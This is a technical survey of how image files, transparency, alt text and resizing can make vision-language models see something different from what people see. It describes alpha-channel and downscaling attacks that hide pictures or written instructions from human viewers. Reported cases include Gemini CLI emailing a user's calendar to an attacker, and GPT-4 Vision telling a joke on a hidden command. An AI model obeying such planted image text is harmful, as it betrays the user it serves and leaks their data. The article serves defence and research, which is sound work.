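# Images whose pixels, transparency, metadata, alt text and OCR text disagree, and how vision-language models handle them

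## How one image reaches a person and a model

A digital image file holds a grid of coloured pixels and, in most formats, other data such as transparency values, camera settings, a date or a caption. A web page that shows the image adds more, such as a written description for people who cannot see it. All these data can disagree about the image's content. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It usually receives a different selection of these data than a person does, so it can describe its input accurately and still describe something that the person does not see.

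Suppose a bus company posts a timetable on its website as a PNG, a common format for graphics with sharp edges. The image is 1,075 pixels wide and 1,520 high, with black lettering on a transparent background. The page describes it as "Timetable for route 12", and the filename is still last year's. One passenger opens the page in a browser, and another asks an assistant built on a VLM when the last bus leaves.

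### From file to screen

The browser first decodes the file by decompressing the data and rebuilding the grid of pixel values. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025) defines a channel as the array of all values of one kind. The red, green and blue channels set each pixel's colour, and the alpha channel sets its opacity, from zero (fully transparent) to a maximum (fully opaque). PNG compression is lossless, so decoding returns these values exactly.

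Adler and colleagues distinguish the stored grid from the "delivered image" that a viewer program builds from it. They specify no format for the delivered image, so the guarantee does not extend to it, and the viewer reproduces the original appearance as closely as it can. To display the timetable, the browser composites it, blending each pixel with the web page's background in proportion to the alpha value. A PNG can include a suggested background colour, but a browser should ignore it. On a page with a dark theme, the passenger may see almost nothing of the black lettering, although no stored value has changed.

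Colours and proportions can also change. A file may specify the colour space of its pixel values; some programs use this information, but simpler ones typically ignore it. A file may also specify that its pixels are not square, but a program may display them as square anyway. The displayed image, meaning what the viewer program or browser puts on the screen, therefore depends on the file, the page, the program and the monitor, so two people can see different versions of the same image even when no model is involved.

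### From file to model

The image's path to the assistant starts with the same decoding, but the later steps differ. Preprocessing means the steps between the file and the model: decoding, colour conversion, resizing and cropping. In Hugging Face's Transformers software library, the *Image Processor* does much of this. It resizes the picture, normalises the pixel values (rescales them to the range the model expects) and converts them into a tensor, an array of numbers the model can compute on.

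Most vision models expect three channels, so the image-loading code converts the picture to plain RGB. It can composite the picture against a background it chooses, or drop the alpha values and keep whatever colours lay underneath. OFASys, a multimodal system, first rotates the picture according to the file's orientation metadata and then converts it to RGB. If the rotation fails, the code skips it without a warning. A phone photo that appears upright on a person's screen could then reach the model sideways, and OpenAI warns developers in its guide to image inputs that its models may misinterpret rotated text and images.

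The image is then cut into patches, small squares that enter the model much as word fragments do in text. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28 × 28 pixels for its Claude models, and many of OpenAI's models use 32 × 32. Each model has a size limit, and larger pictures are usually shrunk. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* uses a page with the timetable's dimensions as its worked example. The page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, but the standard models accept at most 1,568. The service therefore shrinks it to 924 × 1,307 pixels and adds an empty strip at the bottom to bring the height to 1,316, a multiple of 28.

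Anthropic's high-resolution models accept 4,784 patches and take the same timetable at full size. OpenAI's lowest detail setting for GPT-6 Astra fits every picture within 512 × 512 pixels, which would leave the timetable about 362 pixels wide. A departure time 12 pixels tall in the file would reach the model 12, about 10 or about 4 pixels tall, depending on the model and setting.

A vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, turns the patches into lists of numbers. The language model then processes these lists and the words of the prompt as one sequence. The application can add other text to the prompt, such as the page's description of the picture, the file name or a caption. It can also run OCR (optical character recognition), which turns pictured writing into machine-readable text, and paste the result into the prompt. A VLM can also read writing directly from the patches,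 so it may receive the same line of the timetable twice, in two versions. PDFs and similar documents often store extractable text in a text layer, alongside the instructions that draw the page.

The model input is all the pixels and text that reach the model after this processing. A saved copy of the uploaded image is not the model input, and reconstructing that input later is awkward because part of the preprocessing runs in the application and part on the provider's servers.

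### Who receives which channel

Metadata are the non-pixel data in an image file, such as camera settings, location, date, caption and orientation. Alt text is a written substitute for an image, stored in the web page's code rather than in the image file. A person who cannot see the image can hear its alt text in synthesised speech, as HTML5 Accessibility's *old alt text advice* (2024) explains. Search engines and other software also use alt text, according to W3C, which publishes many web standards. Screen readers find alt text in the accessibility tree, a structured text summary of the page that the browser builds for them.

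Browsing agents, AI systems that visit websites and act on a user's behalf, are harder to classify because their designs differ. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sort them by what they read. The agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work mainly from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework, parses the page's HTML. WebSurfer, a component of the AutoGen framework, relies on the accessibility tree and on marks showing which elements it can act on.

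When an agent works from screenshots, the browser first composites and displays the page, as it would for a person, and preprocessing then handles the screenshot like any other picture. The agent therefore sees transparency rendered as a person does, but it can lose the same fine detail as any other VLM. An agent that reads the code avoids both effects, but Kang and colleagues point out that code can expose content that is hidden from people, off the screen or visually played down. An agent reading the code may also find a button earlier than one that has to scroll down to it.

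The table gives the normal case. An application can always pass on more than this.

| Channel | Person looking at the screen | Screen-reader user | VLM called through an API | Browsing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored colours | Yes, after compositing and scaling | No | Yes, after preprocessing | Through screenshots only |
| Alpha channel | Only its effect on the displayed image | No | Rarely as a channel; preprocessing blends or drops it | Only its effect, already in the screenshot |
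| Metadata | Only in a program that lists them, though orientation may turn the picture | No | No, according to OpenAI and Anthropic | Only if it opens the file itself |
| File name | Rarely | Where a page uses it as alt text | Only if the application adds it to the prompt | If it reads the page code |
| Alt text | Only if the image fails to load | Yes, as speech or braille | Only if the application adds it to the prompt | From the page code or accessibility tree |
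| OCR text | Only if a program displays it | Only if a program has run OCR | Only if the application adds it to the prompt | Only if the agent has an OCR tool |

The API column describes a direct API call with no added code. A finished product, such as a shopping assistant or a document reader, wraps that call in its own code, and its users seldom know which extra channels that code forwards to the model.

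### Three kinds of disagreement

A person and a model can describe the same image differently because they receive different pixels, because they interpret the same pixels differently, or because text supplied with the image contradicts it.

A person and a model can receive different pixels from the same image. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) describes pairs of images that have different correct answers to the same question but become identical, bit for bit, after the model's own resizing step. However capable the model is, it cannot tell the two apart and can only guess the answer. With animations, Claude receives only the first frame, while a person watches all of them. An animated PNG may also contain a still image that is not part of the animation, intended for printers and other devices that cannot show movement, so two programs can take unrelated pictures from the same intact file.

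A person and a model can read the same optical illusion differently. A person may see two equal lines as unequal, while VLMs tend to answer questions about such illusions from memorised knowledge, according to *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026). A model that does this would call the lines equal even if someone had redrawn them with different lengths. The paper proposes changing the image itself, for instance by overlaying the two shapes being compared so that any difference in size becomes obvious.

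*Certified Interface Aliases* points out that an observer who has only a model's answers cannot tell whether the evidence never reached the model or the model ignored it. A small example comes from *Best practices for using vision with Claude* (Albert, 2024). Albert showed Claude a speedometer at 140 miles per hour, and Claude answered 140 kilometres per hour. After he added two other dials with correct answers to the prompt, Claude gave the right unit. The picture was the same both times, which suggests that the first answer was a misreading and not the result of missing evidence. But both sample answers were in miles per hour, so Claude could have copied the unit from them without reading the dial any better.

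When a model misses a detail in an image, the right fix depends on whether the detail reached the model. If it didn't, a sharper image helps, but telling the model to look again wastes computation. Looking again can help only if the detail is in the input the model received.

The text attached to an image can contradict it even when the pixels are correct. The bus company may replace the picture and forget to change the file name, or paste in a description of another route. Kang and colleagues put a similar contradiction in a quiz on their test site. The answer buttons have labels in the HTML that do not match the words on the screen, so the button an agent presses shows whether it relied on the visible text or the code. WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard, warns that automated page checkers cannot distinguish phony alt text from correct alt text. It would rather a page-building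 tool leave the text out than make it up.

### Accident, good practice and attack

Most disagreements probably involve no malice. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* uses a handwritten insurance form as an example and warns that small details, such as its email and phone fields, degrade first when the image shrinks. A clerk can read the phone number on the screen, but the model may leave it out or get a digit wrong.

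Other disagreements are appropriate. The bus company's logo shows a red bus, but its alt text may well be "Home" because the logo links to the home page. WHATWG advises tools that generate web pages to base a linked image's alt text on the link's target. A program that flagged every difference between alt text and appearance would wrongly flag pages that serve blind users well.

An attacker creates the disagreement on purpose and relies on the person not noticing it. A seller might upload a product photo with lettering so faint that shoppers overlook it, hoping that an AI shopping assistant will read it and favour the product. Faint lettering could also be a photographer's watermark, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack.

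### Misinformed or instructed

If someone tampers with the timetable so that the model reads the last departure as 23:40 when a person reads 22:40, the model still does what the passenger asked but gives the wrong time. A typographic attack similarly misleads a model by placing writing in a picture to make it misjudge what the picture shows. If the picture instead contains a sentence telling assistants to recommend a certain taxi firm, a model that complies is following a stranger's instruction rather than doing the passenger's task. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in outside content as an instruction from its user.

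The weakness is closely related to a useful feature, the ability to answer questions written inside an image. Albert gave Claude a drawing of a circle with no accompanying text and got a description. When he added a question about the circle's area to the picture and again sent it without a text prompt, Claude worked out the answer, 144π for a radius of 12. The user had written that question and wanted it answered, but a stranger's sentence in a downloaded picture reaches the model through the same patches, and nothing in the pixels records who wrote it.

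Higher resolution or more accurate OCR often helps a misinformed model. It can also make a model more likely to follow an instruction in an image, since the model has to read the instruction before it can obey it. A rule that the model must never take orders from text in an image may stop it from obeying the taxi advertisement, but won't correct the false departure time. A forged notice that route 12 no longer runs falls between these cases, because it contains no order but may still lead an agent that believes it to book the taxi.

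## Transparency and the alpha channel

The software that prepares images for a vision-language model may place a transparent image on a different background from the one a person sees, or drop the alpha values and keep only the stored colours. A bus timetable with black lettering on a transparent background can therefore look normal to a passenger but reach the model as a solid black rectangle.

### The compositing formula

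To composite a pixel, a viewer program takes a weighted average of the stored colour and the background:

displayed = alpha × stored + (1 − alpha) × background

All values run from 0 (black, or fully transparent) to 1 (white, or fully opaque). In a colour image, the program applies the formula separately to red, green and blue, using the same alpha for each.

A dark grey pixel with a stored value of 0.2 and an alpha of 0.25 appears light grey on a white page, because 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. In *AlphaDog* (2025), Xia and Chen found that the browsers they checked use a white background, but Mac Preview uses a mid-grey (150 on a scale of 0 to 255) and Windows 10 Photos uses a dark grey (64).

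| Treatment of the pixel | Background value | Resulting grey |
|---|---|---|
| Composited on a white page | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Composited in Mac Preview | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Composited in Windows 10 Photos | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Composited on black | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Alpha dropped | None | 0.20 |

A dark, mostly transparent pixel looks light grey to a person viewing it on a white page, but the model receives a dark pixel if its software drops the alpha channel.

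Subtracting the stored value from both sides of the formula shows how far the two versions can differ:

displayed − stored = (1 − alpha) ×

Transparency moves a pixel from its stored value towards the background colour, but never past it. On a white background, the displayed image therefore cannot be darker than the stored one, and on black it cannot be lighter. For a browser to show one picture on a white page while the file stores another, the stored picture must be at least as dark as the displayed one at every pixel.

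Colour is more tightly limited because red, green and blue share one alpha value, so the differences between them all shrink by the same factor. On a white, grey or black background, a grey pixel stays grey, and a red pixel can fade but cannot turn blue. The published methods for showing people and models different pictures therefore work on greyscale images, or on grey areas within colour photographs. Xia and Chen explain the limit by saying that alpha cannot change the ratio between the three colours, but this is exact only on a black background. A white background adds the same amount to all three, which brings their ratios closer to one.

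A pixel with an alpha of zero is fully transparent, so its stored colour is not displayed. A file can therefore contain a full-colour photograph and still look like a blank page.

### Ordinary graphics that turn black

In the timetable file, the letters have a stored value of 0 and an alpha of 1, so they are black on any background. The area around them has an alpha of 0, so its stored colour never appears on a screen. The program that saved the file may have stored any colour there, but it is often black.

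If the assistant's software drops alpha, a timetable whose hidden colour is black becomes a black rectangle, with every pixel 0 and the departure times lost. A timetable whose hidden colour is white becomes a readable page, even though the two files look identical in every viewer. If the software composites them on black instead, both are unreadable.

In an example without any AI, vietlq (2017) converted transparent PNGs to JPEG, BMP, GIF and PDF and got black boxes around the text. The fix was to paste the original onto a white image of the same size, using the alpha channel as a mask. This applies the compositing formula with the background set to 1.

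The fault is easy to miss because the file looks normal to the person who uploads it. If a user asks when the last bus leaves and the model guesses or replies that the image is blank, the user will probably blame the model, even though the letters and background have the same pixel value in the image it received.

### Early demonstrations on GPT-4 Vision and Gemini

Two papers from early 2024 used the same gap on purpose. McKee and Noever (2024), in *Transparency Attacks*, stored one greyscale picture in the colour channels and adjusted the alpha channel so that a different picture appeared against a white background. In one example, a person saw an airliner at an airport gate, while the January 2024 version of ChatGPT's vision model described a mushroom cloud. As a control, they uploaded the airliner without an alpha channel, and the model described it correctly, so the error came from the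 handling of transparency rather than weak recognition.

They also trained a small image classifier on two sets of airliner pictures that looked the same to a person. One set had a mushroom cloud in its stored colours, and the classifier learned to separate the sets with 100% accuracy. Someone checking such a training set in an ordinary viewer would see no reason to remove the pictures containing the cloud.

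In a follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, Noever and McKee (2024) showed that the gap between what people and models see can also be used for prompt injection. In one image, human viewers saw a rising stock chart while GPT-4 Vision saw a falling one. In another, hidden text in a portrait of Thomas Edison instructed the model to tell a joke about a Tesla car instead of describing the picture, and it told the joke. However, the model refused when hidden text requested a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing.

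OpenAI and Google have replaced the models tested in both papers several times since, so the results don't show how current products behave. Both papers also present chosen examples without success rates. Noever and McKee's results don't support their conclusion that a fix would require retraining and a change of architecture. The models described the stored colours correctly. The error arose in the code that loaded the file, and a developer can correct that code without changing the model.

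### AlphaDog's 100 recognition systems

Xia and Chen tested the idea on a much larger scale in AlphaDog, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. They read the image-loading code of 80 open-source computer vision models and ran tests on 20 commercial cloud services. Of the 100 systems, 98 dropped the alpha channel. The other two, Google's Bard chatbot and Cloud Vision service, composited the image on a solid background.

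Programmers dropped the alpha channel mostly out of habit. OpenCV, a widely used vision library, reads only the three colour channels by default. TensorFlow's image functions and Pillow, a common Python image library, can also read alpha, but the programmers using them generally kept only the colour channels.

The 98% figure applies more to image recognition software in general than to VLMs. Most of the open-source entries were object detectors and classifiers, including LeNet-5, a handwritten-digit recogniser. Only a few of the 100 could answer questions in text, including ChatGPT-4, Bard and Gemini Pro Vision, which are all old products now.

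The test set had 6,500 images: 2,000 PNGs for systems that drop alpha, 4,000 images in TIFF, WebP, SVG and GIF, and 500 for systems that composite. PNG worked on every system, but many systems rejected at least one of the other formats with an error. In one street scene, people saw a speed limit of 20, but ChatGPT-4 reported 75. The sign was a grey area within a colour photograph, so the limit on colour did not prevent the attack.

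Xia and Chen report a 100% attack success rate. The model receives a clear, ordinary picture of a dog and calls it a dog, which counts as a success because people see a cat. In most other attacks on image classifiers, the attacker distorts a picture until the model misclassifies it. The success rate here depends on whether the software drops the alpha channel and whether the model can recognise dogs, so a more capable model would be at least as easy to fool. Their claim of 100% confidence is slightly overstated, since Amazon's service was 99.9% confident when it misidentified a politician in their own example.

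### Why one image cannot fool all 100 systems

A universal success rate of 100% does not hold for the two Google systems that composite. If a model's software and a person's viewer use the same background, both apply the same formula to the same numbers and produce the same picture, whatever the alpha values are. Xia and Chen accept this condition and built separate images for the exceptions, so their claim that one image works on many systems applies to the 98 that drop alpha, which are the systems they tested it on.

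The paper's account of the exceptions is also inconsistent. The markings in its table suggest that Cloud Vision used white and Bard used black, but the caption gives white for both. Its example of Bard finding a dislocation in an X-ray of a healthy hand used Chrome, which has a white background, so it could only work if Bard composited on another colour, presumably black.

A system that composites on white would be safe from this attack whenever people view the image on white, as they do in most browsers. Xia and Chen's list of realistic combinations of model, thumbnail and viewer backgrounds includes no system that composites on white. It does include one in which the model's software drops alpha, the thumbnail is white and the full-size viewer is black, but their own calculations give no solution for that case. This is because, under the compositing formula, a pixel's value on white minus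 its value on black is always 1 − alpha, so only an opaque pixel looks the same on both.

The paper supports the claim that AlphaDog worked on every tested system that dropped the alpha channel, provided the person's viewer had a suitable background. For the other two systems, the result depends on a match between backgrounds that the paper describes inconsistently.

### What people noticed

The human test had 20 participants from a US university campus, aged 18 to 45. All of them identified the picture meant for people, and none noticed anything odd. With a group that small, the result is compatible with up to about 14% of similar people noticing something (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

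The viewer's background matters more. Suppose one pixel has a stored value of 0.2 and an alpha of 0.25, and its neighbour has a stored value of 0.6 and an alpha of 0.5. On white, both appear as 0.80, so the boundary between them is invisible. On Mac Preview's grey background they appear as 0.49 and 0.59, and on black as 0.05 and 0.30, so a faint outline of the stored picture shows.

Xia and Chen reduced this leak by darkening the stored picture. For grey viewers, they report a mean squared error below 0.08 between the intended and displayed pictures, after normalising both, and take this as confirmation that people would notice nothing. An error close to that limit would mean a typical difference of about 0.28 per pixel, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. The error figure also does not distinguish an even change in brightness, which people might miss, from the outline of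 a second picture, which they might notice.

Xia and Chen point out that such files could also be used for fraud without any model being involved, because a document could show different contents to two parties who open it in different viewers.

### The histogram detector

AlphaDog also proposes a detector based on the limit on brightness. On a white background, the stored picture has to be darker than the displayed one, and hiding it well required separating the two brightness ranges almost completely. The detector makes one version of the image without alpha and 256 versions composited on every shade from black to white. It then compares their brightness histograms, which count how many pixels have each shade. If the histogram of the version without alpha overlaps with any of the others by less than 5%, the detector flags the file.

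The detector made no mistakes on 1,000 ordinary PNGs from online sources and 1,000 attack images. An attacker could try to evade it by letting the histograms overlap more, but Xia and Chen show that this exposes the hidden picture. In their example, which hid a dog in a picture of a cat, the dog's silhouette appeared at 5% overlap and the dog was clearly visible at 20%.

The perfect score probably would not hold for all files, because the attack images in this test replaced a whole picture with another of the same size. If only a road sign changes and the rest of the photograph is opaque, most pixels are identical in every version, so the whole-image histograms still overlap heavily. A detector that compares them would miss the sign unless it also checked smaller areas.

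The detector could also make the opposite error and flag a harmless graphic. If the timetable has black stored under its transparent areas, the version without alpha is entirely black, while the version on white is black only where there are letters. If the lettering covers 4% of the page, the overlap is 4%, and the detector would report an attack. The warning would still be useful because the model would receive an unreadable page, even though the bus company intended no attack.

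### Alpha in video

Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended AlphaDog to video in *Can You Trust What You See?*, calling the attack α-Cloak. Common formats such as MP4 normally have no alpha channel, but WebM and Apple's ProRes 4444 do. Among the players they checked, VLC, QuickTime and Apple TV put black behind a transparent video, while YouTube and Google Drive use grey.

On a black background, the formula reduces to displayed = alpha × stored. This reverses the brightness condition, so the version people see must be darker than the version stored for the model. A file designed for a white web page may therefore reveal its hidden picture in a video player with a black background, and vice versa.

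Yi and colleagues combined ten driving videos meant to be visible to people with ten hidden videos meant for the model. They ran the results through five object detectors: three versions of YOLO, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. They then measured how much the boxes drawn by each detector overlapped with the labelled objects in 21 candidate videos. The hidden video was the closest match every time, so they claimed a 100% success rate. The average overlap was 44% with the hidden video and 8% with the visible one. The score averages only over boxes that the detector drew, so missed objects do not lower it. It therefore indicates which video the detector processed, but is a poor measure of how completely it recognised the scene.

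The paper also tested Open-VCLIP, a model that matches video clips to written labels, on 6,660 combined clips of human activities. The hidden activity was the model's first choice for 71.56% of clips and among its first five for 90.68%. The figures for the visible activity were 0.06% and 1.83%. These results are strong evidence that the model processed the hidden clip, but they contradict the abstract's claim of 100% success in all scenarios. The paper's text also misreports the top-five figure of over 90% as the first-choice figure.

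Yi and colleagues show three examples from Gemini-2.0-Flash, and in each one the model's description matched the hidden video. One hidden video showed hands knitting, and the model added that the image quality made the stitch hard to identify. These examples show that the mismatch could occur in a commercial VLM of that generation, but not how often. Yi and colleagues did not test human viewers, so their claim that people notice nothing rests on the fusion method and their own viewing.

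The paper presents self-driving cars as a possible target. The attack does not work through a road scene in front of the lens, because a camera records opaque pixels. The attacker needs a way to feed a prepared file into the system, such as the cloud upload the authors assume. Services that accept videos from strangers, for moderation or search, fit that condition more naturally.

### How software handles alpha now

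Loading code has improved since those tests, at least in some open-source software. vLLM, server software that many organisations use to run VLMs, now pastes RGBA (red, green, blue and alpha) images onto white by default and lets the operator choose another background colour. The image processor for Pixtral, a VLM from Mistral, also composites on white, according to the Hugging Face forum thread *RGBA -> RGB default background color vs padding color*. The *RGBA* documentation for Kornia, a vision library, describes the same default.

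A PNG without an alpha channel can still contain transparency, because a short data block called tRNS can make particular colours transparent. Software that handles RGBA correctly can therefore still mishandle some transparent PNGs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) describes this flaw in vLLM versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0. The software composited RGBA images properly but used Pillow's plain RGB conversion for other transparent images, which discards or changes the transparency. In an image with a colour palette, the transparent entry became an ordinary colour, often black or white. Overlays that transparency had softened or hidden became solid.

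vLLM mishandled greyscale images with an alpha channel in the same way. AlphaDog works on greys, so vLLM's correct handling of RGBA would not have applied to an attack image saved in the compact grey-plus-alpha format.

GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) rates the flaw 4.8 out of 10 (medium) and classes it as an "interpretation conflict", meaning that two programs read the same data differently. NIST's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server among the affected products. OSV records a merged fix, and vLLM's current code checks for all these forms of transparency. The advisories show that in mid-2026 a widely used program could still give a model a different picture from the one on the screen, but they do not measure how often this led a model to give a wrong answer.

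None of the papers on AlphaDog, α-Cloak or the 2024 demonstrations tested a model released in 2026, so their success rates may not hold for current services. A service can change how it handles transparency without changing its model, and products from the same company may handle it differently. Xia and Chen found that Google's Bard composited images, while its Gemini Pro Vision API dropped the alpha channel.

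Xia and Chen describe a test that developers can run on a service, using a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red. If the model answers "red", the software has dropped alpha. If it answers "white" or "black", the software has composited the image on that colour. The vLLM case is a reason to repeat the test with a tRNS image and a greyscale image with alpha, because a service that handles one form correctly may still mishandle the others.

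### What flattening fixes

Flattening means compositing an image onto a solid background and then discarding the alpha channel. It removes the colours stored under fully transparent pixels, so the model no longer depends on values that people can't see. With a white background, the black timetable becomes readable, and an AlphaDog image designed for a browser becomes the picture that people see there. Yi and colleagues also recommend flattening video, but onto black, to match most of the players in their survey.

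The difficulty in flattening a transparent image is choosing the background colour. A white logo designed for a dark page header disappears on white, and black lettering disappears on black. In the GitHub discussion *What is impact on the image embedding result*, opened by githubusersel, a reply calls compositing the correct method but says the right colour depends on the image. It says white is probably the better guess on average, though some images are meant for dark backgrounds. A screenshot includes the correct colour because the browser has already drawn the image on the page's background, but a service that receives only the uploaded file has to guess.

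A wrong guess about the background also lets someone deliberately make an image that looks different after flattening than it does in a person's viewer. If the service flattens onto white and the viewer uses a darker background, the pixel's two values differ by (1 − alpha) × (1 − viewer background). For the example pixel in Mac Preview, the difference is 0.75 × 0.41, or about 0.31. On black it is 0.75, which is more than enough to hide a second picture. Flattening onto several backgrounds and comparing the results can expose such a file, but it takes extra processing.

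The result also depends on whether a program flattens an image before or after resizing it. Suppose a program shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring pixels, one opaque white and the other fully transparent with black stored underneath. If the program flattens onto white first, both pixels are white and so is their average. If it first averages the colours and alphas separately, it gets a stored value of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.5, which becomes 0.75 on white. The hidden black then shows as a grey fringe, which would not appear if the image were displayed on white at full size. According to the forum thread, Pixtral's processor flattens images onto white but pads them with black, so a transparent page can reach the model with a black border.

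Flattening changes only pixels that are at least partly transparent. Lettering that is faint but opaque reaches the model exactly as before.

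## Resizing and what it reveals or removes

Shrinking an image recalculates every pixel, whereas flattening leaves opaque pixels alone. Shrinking can make fine detail fade, disappear or turn into a pattern that people don't see in the full-size image.

Services shrink images mainly to save computation, since doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 image, which needs 35,344 patches at full size and exceeds the limit of 30,000. At GPT-5.6's "high" detail setting, the service reduces it to 2,500 patches, or about 1,600 × 1,600 pixels.

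### How a new pixel gets its value

To shrink an image, a program lays a coarser grid over the original and calculates one value for each cell. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel and ignores the rest. Bilinear resizing averages the surrounding 2 × 2 block, giving closer pixels more weight. Bicubic resizing uses a 4 × 4 block and a cubic curve that gives the outer pixels slightly negative weights, which keeps edges sharper. Area averaging takes the mean of all the original pixels each new pixel covers.

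In the pixel row 9 9 1 9 9 9 1 9, 9 is white and 1 is nearly black. The row could be a slice through two thin pen strokes on white paper. Shrinking it to a quarter of its width turns each group of four pixels into one.

| Method | What it uses from each group of four | New row |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, if the third pixel counts as closest | 1 | 1 1 |
| Nearest neighbour, if the first pixel counts as closest | 9 | 9 9 |
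| Basic bilinear | The middle two, equally | 5 5 |
| Basic bicubic | All four, weighted −1/16, 9/16, 9/16, −1/16 | 4.5 4.5 |
| Area averaging | All four, equally | 7 7 |

Three-quarters of the original row is white, but keeping only the third pixel of each group of four makes the new row solid black, while keeping only the first makes it entirely white. This is called aliasing, where a pattern too fine for the new grid appears as a coarser pattern or a flat tone that misrepresents it. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, recovering a repeating pattern requires more than two samples per repetition. The strokes repeat every four pixels, so the new row has only one sample per repetition.

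A smoothing filter reduces aliasing by removing the fine pattern before sampling. If the program first replaces each pixel with the average of itself and the next three, every pixel in the repeating row becomes 7, so it makes no difference which one the program keeps. The result preserves the row's average value but loses the strokes.

Bilinear and bicubic resizing include this protection only if the software widens the block of pixels it averages as the reduction grows. The basic versions skip more of the image as it shrinks further. When an image is reduced to an eighth of its width and height, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones. Nearest neighbour uses one of them, basic bilinear four and basic bicubic 16. The model's picture then depends on a small share of the original pixels, while a person looking at the original sees mostly the others.

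### Hidden instructions in production systems

Security researchers exploited this gap before VLMs were common. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) traces the idea to Xiao and colleagues, who in 2019 made images whose content changed when standard software shrank them. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues analysed how the interaction between sampling and filtering makes this possible, and proposed a defence. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) warned that some common vision systems were vulnerable in their default settings. These early attacks usually aimed to make a classifier recognise a different object or scene.

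In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, showed that the same flaw could deliver a written instruction to a VLM. The person saw an ordinary picture with large dark areas. After the service had shrunk it, the model received a picture with legible text in those areas. The attack worked on these products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
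- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, reached through a separate command-line program
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent product

Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio showed a preview of the full-size original, so a user who checked it would have been falsely reassured.

Trail of Bits had to work out how each product shrank its images, because software libraries implement the same resizing method with different smoothing and alignment. An image made for one product may fail on another. The firm demonstrated the attack on all six products but did not report how often it succeeded.

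### From a misreading to a data leak

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the hidden instruction made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The assistant had access to the calendar and to email through Zapier, a service that links applications. Zapier's default configuration set the "trust" option to true, which let the assistant use these tools without asking the user. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to stop the email after the model had read the instruction.

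Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or, if they have to shrink images, show the user the version that the model receives. The firm advises against simply switching to the resizing method that seems least vulnerable, because attacks are not limited to the three methods it tested. It considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit approval before text in an image can start a sensitive action, which would also protect against instructions that were never hidden.

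Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark. Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* lists the "trust" option as off by default, so the risky value in the demonstration came from Zapier's configuration. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes another safeguard. In a folder the user has not marked as trusted, Gemini CLI always asks before running a tool and does not connect to outside tool servers such as Zapier's. Neither Google page mentions the attack. Both safeguards limit what a misled model can do, but they don't change the image it receives.

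Anthropic, whose products were not on Trail of Bits' list, now offers something close to the firm's first recommendation. Developers can set Anthropic's API to reject an oversized image with an error instead of shrinking it. The API does this by default for screenshots that an application returns to the computer-use and browser-use tools. Anthropic also publishes code that calculates the exact dimensions of a shrunken image, but the dimensions alone are not enough for a faithful preview. The row 9 9 1 9 can become black, white or grey at the same final size, depending on how it is shrunk.

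### Chameleon and its missing control

Zeeshan and Satti automated the search for images that mislead a model after shrinking. Their program alters an image slightly, scores the reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash and uses the score to choose the next alteration. They ran 100 trials with each of two search methods, using 20 images with dimensions such as 4,368 × 4,368 pixels, and report success rates of 87% and 91%.

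These results show little about the effect of resizing, because the paper reports no test of the altered images at full size. The alterations could have misled the model without any shrinking. They also succeeded at about the same rate (86% to 92%) with every resizing method tested, whereas Trail of Bits needed a different approach for each method. One would expect such similar rates if something other than aliasing caused most of the errors.

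It is also unclear what counted as success. A second measure, which counts any unintended classification or response, has exactly the same values as the success rate. In some successful trials, the model may therefore have given a wrong answer rather than followed a hidden instruction.

Zeeshan and Satti's abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, against 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt to the model's replies, but they present no results for that comparison. They report an average of 23.4 rounds per success with the faster method, and 26 seconds per call to the model. At one call per round, that would take about ten minutes, which conflicts with the average of 127 seconds they give.

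The changes are described as imperceptible, but this was not tested with viewers. The average distance between the original and altered images corresponds to about 18 to 22 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, which people could well notice in a smooth area such as a clear sky.

### Instructions that survive smoothing

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, compared each image at two sizes. They used an image generator to build written instructions into busy scenes such as woven fabric and dense foliage, combining 30 instructions with 10 types of scene to make 300 test images. Each image was 512 pixels square, and they shrank a copy to 64 pixels with Lanczos resizing, which resembles bicubic but uses a larger block of pixels.

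Four VLMs were asked to describe each image at 512 and 64 pixels and report any text. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the descriptions without seeing the images and judged whether they contained the hidden instruction. An attack succeeded if a VLM missed the instruction at 512 pixels and found it at 64. On average, 58.75% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 54.33% on Gemini-3-Flash to 62.67% on Qwen3.5-Plus. An existing image generator without the study's extra training reached 41.08%.

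The measure is whether the same model's answers differ between the two image sizes. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people can see the text at full size, and they do not claim that people cannot. The measure also leaves out some dangerous images, because an attack counts as a failure if the model reads the instruction at both sizes, even though the model could still obey the instruction.

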